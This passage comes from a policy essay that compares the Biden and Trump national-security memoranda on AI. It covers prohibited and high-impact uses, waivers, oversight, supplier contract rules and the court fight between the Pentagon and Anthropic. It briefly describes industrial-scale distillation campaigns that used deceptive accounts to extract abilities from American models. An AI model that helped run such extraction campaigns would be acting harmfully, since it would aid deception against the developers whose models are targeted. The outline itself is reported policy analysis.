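The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than government direction. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate technique in itself and objected to the campaigns' deception and scale.

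China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation a common practice and accused Washington of double standards because American companies had reported distilling Chinese models. It also objected to American user agreements that exclude whole regions, and threatened countermeasures. The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

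The Commerce Ministry makes a fair point about the technique but did not discuss the fake accounts. Its comparison is also uneven, since the developers of the Chinese models it mentioned had opened them to companies worldwide. Anthropic, however, has a commercial interest in the dispute, and the agencies' hedged wording about Beijing suggests that they lacked firm evidence of state control.

It is unclear how much distillation threatens the American lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as developers got better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that learns from a rival's released models also tends to stay behind them, but it can follow closely and cheaply, which reduces the return on the huge sums American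 companies spend to stay ahead.

### Talking to competitors

Biden also left room for cooperation by requiring the State Department's strategy on international AI norms to include "guidance on engaging with competitors". The Center for Data Innovation's *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (2024) called the section on international governance the weakest and least developed part of the memorandum, and unconvincing given the state of world politics. Biden's defenders could cite the UN General Assembly resolution that China had co-sponsored, though such resolutions are not binding.

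The Framework prohibited agencies from using AI to remove "a human in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. For example, an AI system could help detect an incoming missile, but it could not send the president a warning critical to that decision without human involvement. The public text does not specify how closely the human must check the AI's work.

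The Defense Department had already made the same commitment in almost the same words in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, but the diplomacy around it was new. Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI risk, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for what Sullivan called a "candid and constructive initial conversation". CSIS thought the Americans had probably raised nuclear launch decisions there. On 16 November 2024, 23 days after Biden signed NSM-25, he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

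The Lima statement was narrower than the Framework because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings and orders around it. Neither government offered a way to check the other's compliance. Still, the statement was a specific commitment from China on military AI, and the Framework made the American commitment more credible by turning the same principle into a rule for American agencies. Trump did not repeat the rule in NSPM-11. The diplomacy continued, and in its September 2026 reply the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI.

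### What Trump kept

Trump kept the goal of protecting American AI companies and gave more specific orders. In section 4(c) of NSPM-11, he ordered partnerships with companies by 3 October 2026, partly to stop "malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships can include threat intelligence, staff vetting and better data center security. In section 4(e), he ordered the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. This order is more direct than Biden's 90-day review of foreign spying on American AI, but it covers foreign technology, its uses and the policies behind it.

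Trump's record on chips is more mixed. Sullivan had said in his speech that a worldwide approach to chip exports was coming, and the Commerce Department published it as a rule in January 2025. Under Trump, the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, though not its newer Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers in return for the government receiving 25 percent of the sales. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. By Biden's reasoning, the sales give away some of the advantage in chips that supports the American lead in AI.

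Trump departed furthest from the memorandum in his immigration policy. In September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, with exceptions in the national interest. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled workers. NSM-25, which was still in force, made the entry of foreign AI experts a national security priority.

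## Limits on the government's own use of AI

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* applied to new and existing AI in national security systems. Agencies' other uses of AI stayed under M-24-10, a March 2024 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). If the Army used one chatbot to answer questions about parking permits and another to summarize intercepted messages, the OMB memo would normally have covered the first and the Framework the second. Agencies could do basic research, try out a product before buying it and run controlled tests without applying the Framework.

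Biden left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to an existing policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review some systems before development and again before fielding. The directive covered a drone that picks its own targets, for example, while the Framework covered separate software that helped analysts count vehicles in satellite images.

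### Three classes of use

The Framework put special rules on three classes of use:

- **Prohibited uses.** There were nine, including one on nuclear launch decisions.
- **High-impact uses.** Here the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to security, rights or safety. Agencies had to presume that a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or identifying people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action.
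- **Uses affecting federal personnel.** Here the output is "a significant basis" for a decision with a serious effect on a service member, a civilian employee or someone with a job offer. Hiring, promotion and medical diagnosis are examples.

A use could belong to two classes at once. For example, software that searches for spies among an agency's own analysts is high-impact and also affects federal personnel. Department heads could add categories to the lists and had to publish any unclassified additions to the first two lists. The White House encouraged, but did not require, agencies to apply the safeguards to uses outside the lists.

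### The wording of the bans

All nine bans applied to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing something listed, and further wording narrowed each one.

| Banned use | Limiting words | What an agency could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling or tracking people for exercising their rights | "based solely on" | Track them for their speech plus another factor |
| Suppressing free speech or access to a lawyer | "Unlawfully" | Impose burdens that the law allows |
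| Disadvantaging people by race, sex, religion and similar traits | "Unlawfully" | Make distinctions that the law allows |
| Inferring emotions | "except for a lawful and justified reason" | Monitor the health of consenting staff |
| Inferring religion, race or politics from biometrics | "relying solely on" | Combine a face scan with other data |
| Estimating casualties before a strike | "without" testing and trained oversight | Use a tested and supervised system |
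| Deciding immigration status | "final determination" | Have AI recommend a decision |
| Issuing intelligence reports based only on AI | "without sufficient warnings" | Issue them with a warning |
| Removing humans from nuclear launch decisions | "critical" | Automate less critical supporting work |

Suppose an agency's software flags people who criticize American foreign policy online and have also bought a drone. The first ban does not apply, because speech is not the only basis for the flag. The ban would apply if the second factor were attending a peaceful protest, because both factors would then be protected rights. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center both criticized the word "solely" in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions, arguing that agencies can nearly always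 point to a second reason. They are right that the ban stops only an agency that cannot name another reason, though there is a case for the word, because speech can be relevant evidence, for instance when someone praises a terrorist group and then buys explosives. The main restraint on the software in this example would be the high-impact rules, which apply if the agency uses the flags to classify people as threats.

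A system that recommends whether to grant asylum is also allowed, as long as an officer makes the final determination. It is presumed to be high-impact because it influences the outcome. The case is harder to judge if the officer spends a minute on each application and accepts 99 percent of the recommendations, since the officer is still formally deciding. Agencies had to guard against "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, but the Framework did not set a minimum review time or any other way to measure whether the officer had really considered the case. If the asylum software is not part of a national security system, OMB's rules apply instead.

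The rule on casualty estimates allows the use of AI under two conditions. A commander may use AI to estimate how many civilians are in a building before an air strike if the system has passed rigorous testing for that kind of use and the trained people responsible for such estimates oversee it with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The use is banned if, for example, the target is an apartment block and the developers tested the system only on isolated desert compounds. The Framework does not specify how accurate the system must be.

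### Taking a watchlist system through the rules

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants software that searches travel records and flags possible terrorists for a watchlist. This is a high-impact use. From 22 April 2025, the department had to take these steps before using it:

1. **Assess benefits and risks.** Officials state the purpose, show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives, list the ways it could fail and check the quality of the data. If a vendor will not share its training data, the department must get an adequate description. Unless the benefits "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, it should not use the software.
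2. **Test it in realistic conditions.** If the tests do not confirm that the software works as intended and that the risks are under control, the department should not use it.
3. **Get an independent review.** The reviewer must not have been directly involved in development but can work for the same department. This step applies only "to the extent practicable".
4. **Check for bias.** Officials compare the error rates for different demographic groups, where relevant, and address factors that may cause unlawful discrimination.
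5. **Train the operators.** They learn the software's limits and how it tends to fail.
6. **Assign human responsibility.** Named people answer for decisions, risky cases go to senior leaders, and staff have a way to report misuse.

After that, the department has to keep monitoring the software, review it periodically and deal with new risks.

The second step matters a great deal for rare threats. Suppose the software catches 99 percent of terrorists and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. In a laboratory test with equal numbers of both, 99 of every 100 flags would be correct. Among a million travelers who include ten terrorists, it would flag those ten and about 10,000 innocent people, so about one flag in a thousand would be correct. The Framework left the department to decide whether the benefits outweighed the harm to the 10,000 innocent people.

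Agencies using AI that affected federal personnel also had to consult the workforce, tell people when AI had informed a decision against them, and offer a human review on appeal where practicable. An analyst who lost access to classified information partly because of AI would therefore normally be told, but the Framework gave no such right to a traveler on the watchlist.

### Waivers

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these safeguards for a particular system for up to a year and renew the waiver any number of times. The officer had to explain in writing why following the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. Before deciding, the officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials",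 so a civil liberties officer did not always have to be involved.

The chief AI officer had to tell the agency's leaders about any waiver immediately, and the department head and the National Security Advisor within three days. Civil liberties and privacy officers had to describe every waiver in their annual reports, subject to secrecy rules. The only figures that departments had to publish were the total number of waivers and the number still active, which would not show whether a waiver was for translation software or for tracking people.

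A chief AI officer could waive the safeguards but not the nine bans. For example, the officer could exempt the watchlist software from independent review, but could not exempt an untested casualty estimator from the conditions in the ban that covered it.

### The argument that rules speed adoption

In his War College speech, Sullivan said that "uncertainty breeds caution". People who doubt that a system is safe or reliable are slower to experiment with it, he argued, so good safeguards would help the security agencies move faster. He gave the example of the early railroads, where safety standards let trains run faster. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), an official similarly said that agencies try less when they don't know what the law allows.

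This is plausible, particularly for a cautious official whose lawyer cannot say whether a project is allowed. But neither speaker offered figures, and the effect depends on how clear the rules are. The ban on deciding immigration cases by AI is fairly clear, but the lawyer would still struggle to say whether a project meets "appropriate levels of judgment and care." The railroad example also fits some safeguards better than others. A railroad loses money when its trains crash, but an agency that wrongly puts a traveler on a watchlist may never notice the mistake, so checks that protect outsiders can take up the agency's time without helping it.

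In the Just Security collection, Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that the limits could be too strict. He wrote that China would not respect them, so the government should keep checking that its lists did not rule out useful applications. Biden's officials could answer that they intended to update the Framework regularly.

### Self-policing and secrecy

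In a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), civil-society groups had asked for rules at least as strong as OMB's, and for enough openness that Congress and the public could understand how agencies were using AI. The Framework met much of the first request. Patel thought its safeguards broadly resembled OMB's and welcomed the added check on data quality. But she was disappointed by the lack of openness, writing that the work would happen "almost entirely behind closed doors". The public would not know which programs came under the Framework and which under OMB's memo.

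Toomey's main complaint was that agencies could "continue policing themselves". The chief AI officer's job description supports this, since the same person was supposed to promote AI, remove barriers to its use, oversee compliance and grant waivers, and could also carry out the independent review. Patel added that the Homeland Security Department's internal watchdogs had repeatedly failed to stop religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. According to the Brennan Center, congressional auditors found in February 2024 that the department's inventory of its AI uses was incomplete.

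But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official, said in the same collection that the documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than the law strictly required. Oversight officials also had to report directly to the head or deputy head of their agency. Toomey wanted a role for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, but outside oversight can be fragile too. Trump removed three of the board's members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum.

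Waivers are easier to defend, because an agency cannot reasonably wait a month for an independent review if software might reveal an attack planned for next week. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, accepted that the government would want such flexibility, but objected to intelligence agencies running the waiver process and "grading [their] own homework". Her objection is stronger because waivers can be renewed without limit, while emergencies do not usually last for years.

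Some secrecy is also justified, because a terrorist who knew what the watchlist software looked for could avoid it. That is a reason to withhold details from the public, but not from members of Congress cleared to see them. Ashley Deeks, a former White House lawyer, pointed out that NSM-25 required reports to the president and the National Security Advisor but none to Congress. This seems to me the strongest criticism, because Biden could have required reports to Congress without revealing anything to an adversary.

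Agencies were supposed to publish waiver figures and oversight reports each year, and the Framework was in force long enough for about one round.

### What Trump put in its place

In NSPM-11, Trump replaced the Framework's lists with general principles and made commanders and agency heads answerable for following them. The White House text bases public trust in the military on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". They must also test their systems and make sure people can monitor and correct them.

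The three earlier cases have different results under these principles. The software that flags critics who buy drones is allowed if the surveillance is lawful, and NSPM-11 itself does not require a bias check or an independent review. It also has no rule against letting AI make the final decision on an asylum claim, though other laws may prevent that. A commander who wants a casualty estimate still needs a tested system and is responsible for the result, but the specific ban on untested estimates is gone.

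In *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, complained that the Framework lacked clear independent oversight. EPIC was harsher about the Framework's replacement in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which argues that Trump promised to respect rights but gave agencies little information on how to do it. EPIC also objected to the references to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States, such as asylum applicants, have rights too. Trump separately required agencies to respect the Constitution, which also protects noncitizens, so the wording matters most for privacy rules that go beyond the Constitution.

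EPIC was writing four days after the signing, and Trump had also ordered a more detailed policy on governing AI. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems, had until 3 September 2026 to issue it. It was to follow M-25-21, OMB's newer memo for civilian agencies, as closely as appropriate. The ACLU found that the memo kept human oversight, monitoring, and remedies and appeals, but dropped the explicit requirement to notify people of adverse decisions made by AI. A policy that copied those rules could give the traveler on the watchlist a right of appeal that the Framework did not, although an appeal is of limited use to someone who doesn't know that AI was involved. NSPM-11 does not require the two bodies to publish the policy.

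The Pentagon's update of Directive 3000.09 was due the same day. It was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than rewriting them. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

### Contracts as a means of control

Trump was more specific about suppliers. His ban on supplier shut-offs also covers material changes that a company makes without the government's knowledge and approval. For example, a developer would need permission before sending out an update that makes its model refuse targeting questions.

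NSPM-11's order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies applies as far as the law allows and also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. Trump's exceptions let an agency keep a supplier, unlike Biden's waivers, which let it skip a safeguard. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the memorandum's general principles into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

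The case for these rules is that soldiers should not lose a tool during an operation because a company disapproves of it. The White House also presented the memorandum as a way to give them the best systems while preserving clear lines of accountability. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, both saw merit in the emphasis on accountability. But Horowitz doubted that people would trust this White House to apply it, since accountability within the chain of command works only if those at the top respect outside checks.

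### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Both authors traced the contract rules to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to drop two contract limits that barred the model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

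The Framework was still in force during the standoff, but it would not have settled the matter, because Anthropic was asking for firmer limits than Biden had set. The Framework banned neither use outright. It left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, and it banned tracking people only when their exercise of protected rights was the sole basis for it.

NSPM-11 settles part of the dispute in the government's favor by barring companies from keeping the power to switch off a system in use. It is less clear whether a company breaks the rules merely by asking for limits in a contract, since a written restriction is not obviously a "capability to prevent use". It becomes one if the company can suspend the service when it thinks the customer has broken the terms. The government's argument is stronger for systems that troops already rely on than for contracts it has not yet signed, because before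 signing it can still buy from someone else. Horowitz asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

The courts have since ruled on the Pentagon's power to exclude Anthropic. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

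Nguyen thought the dispute had left open whether the developer, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the government may do with AI. He wanted Congress to write both the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised weapons rules into law. But this would change little unless Congress also defined which kinds of AI surveillance are unlawful, because the Pentagon was already asking only for lawful uses.
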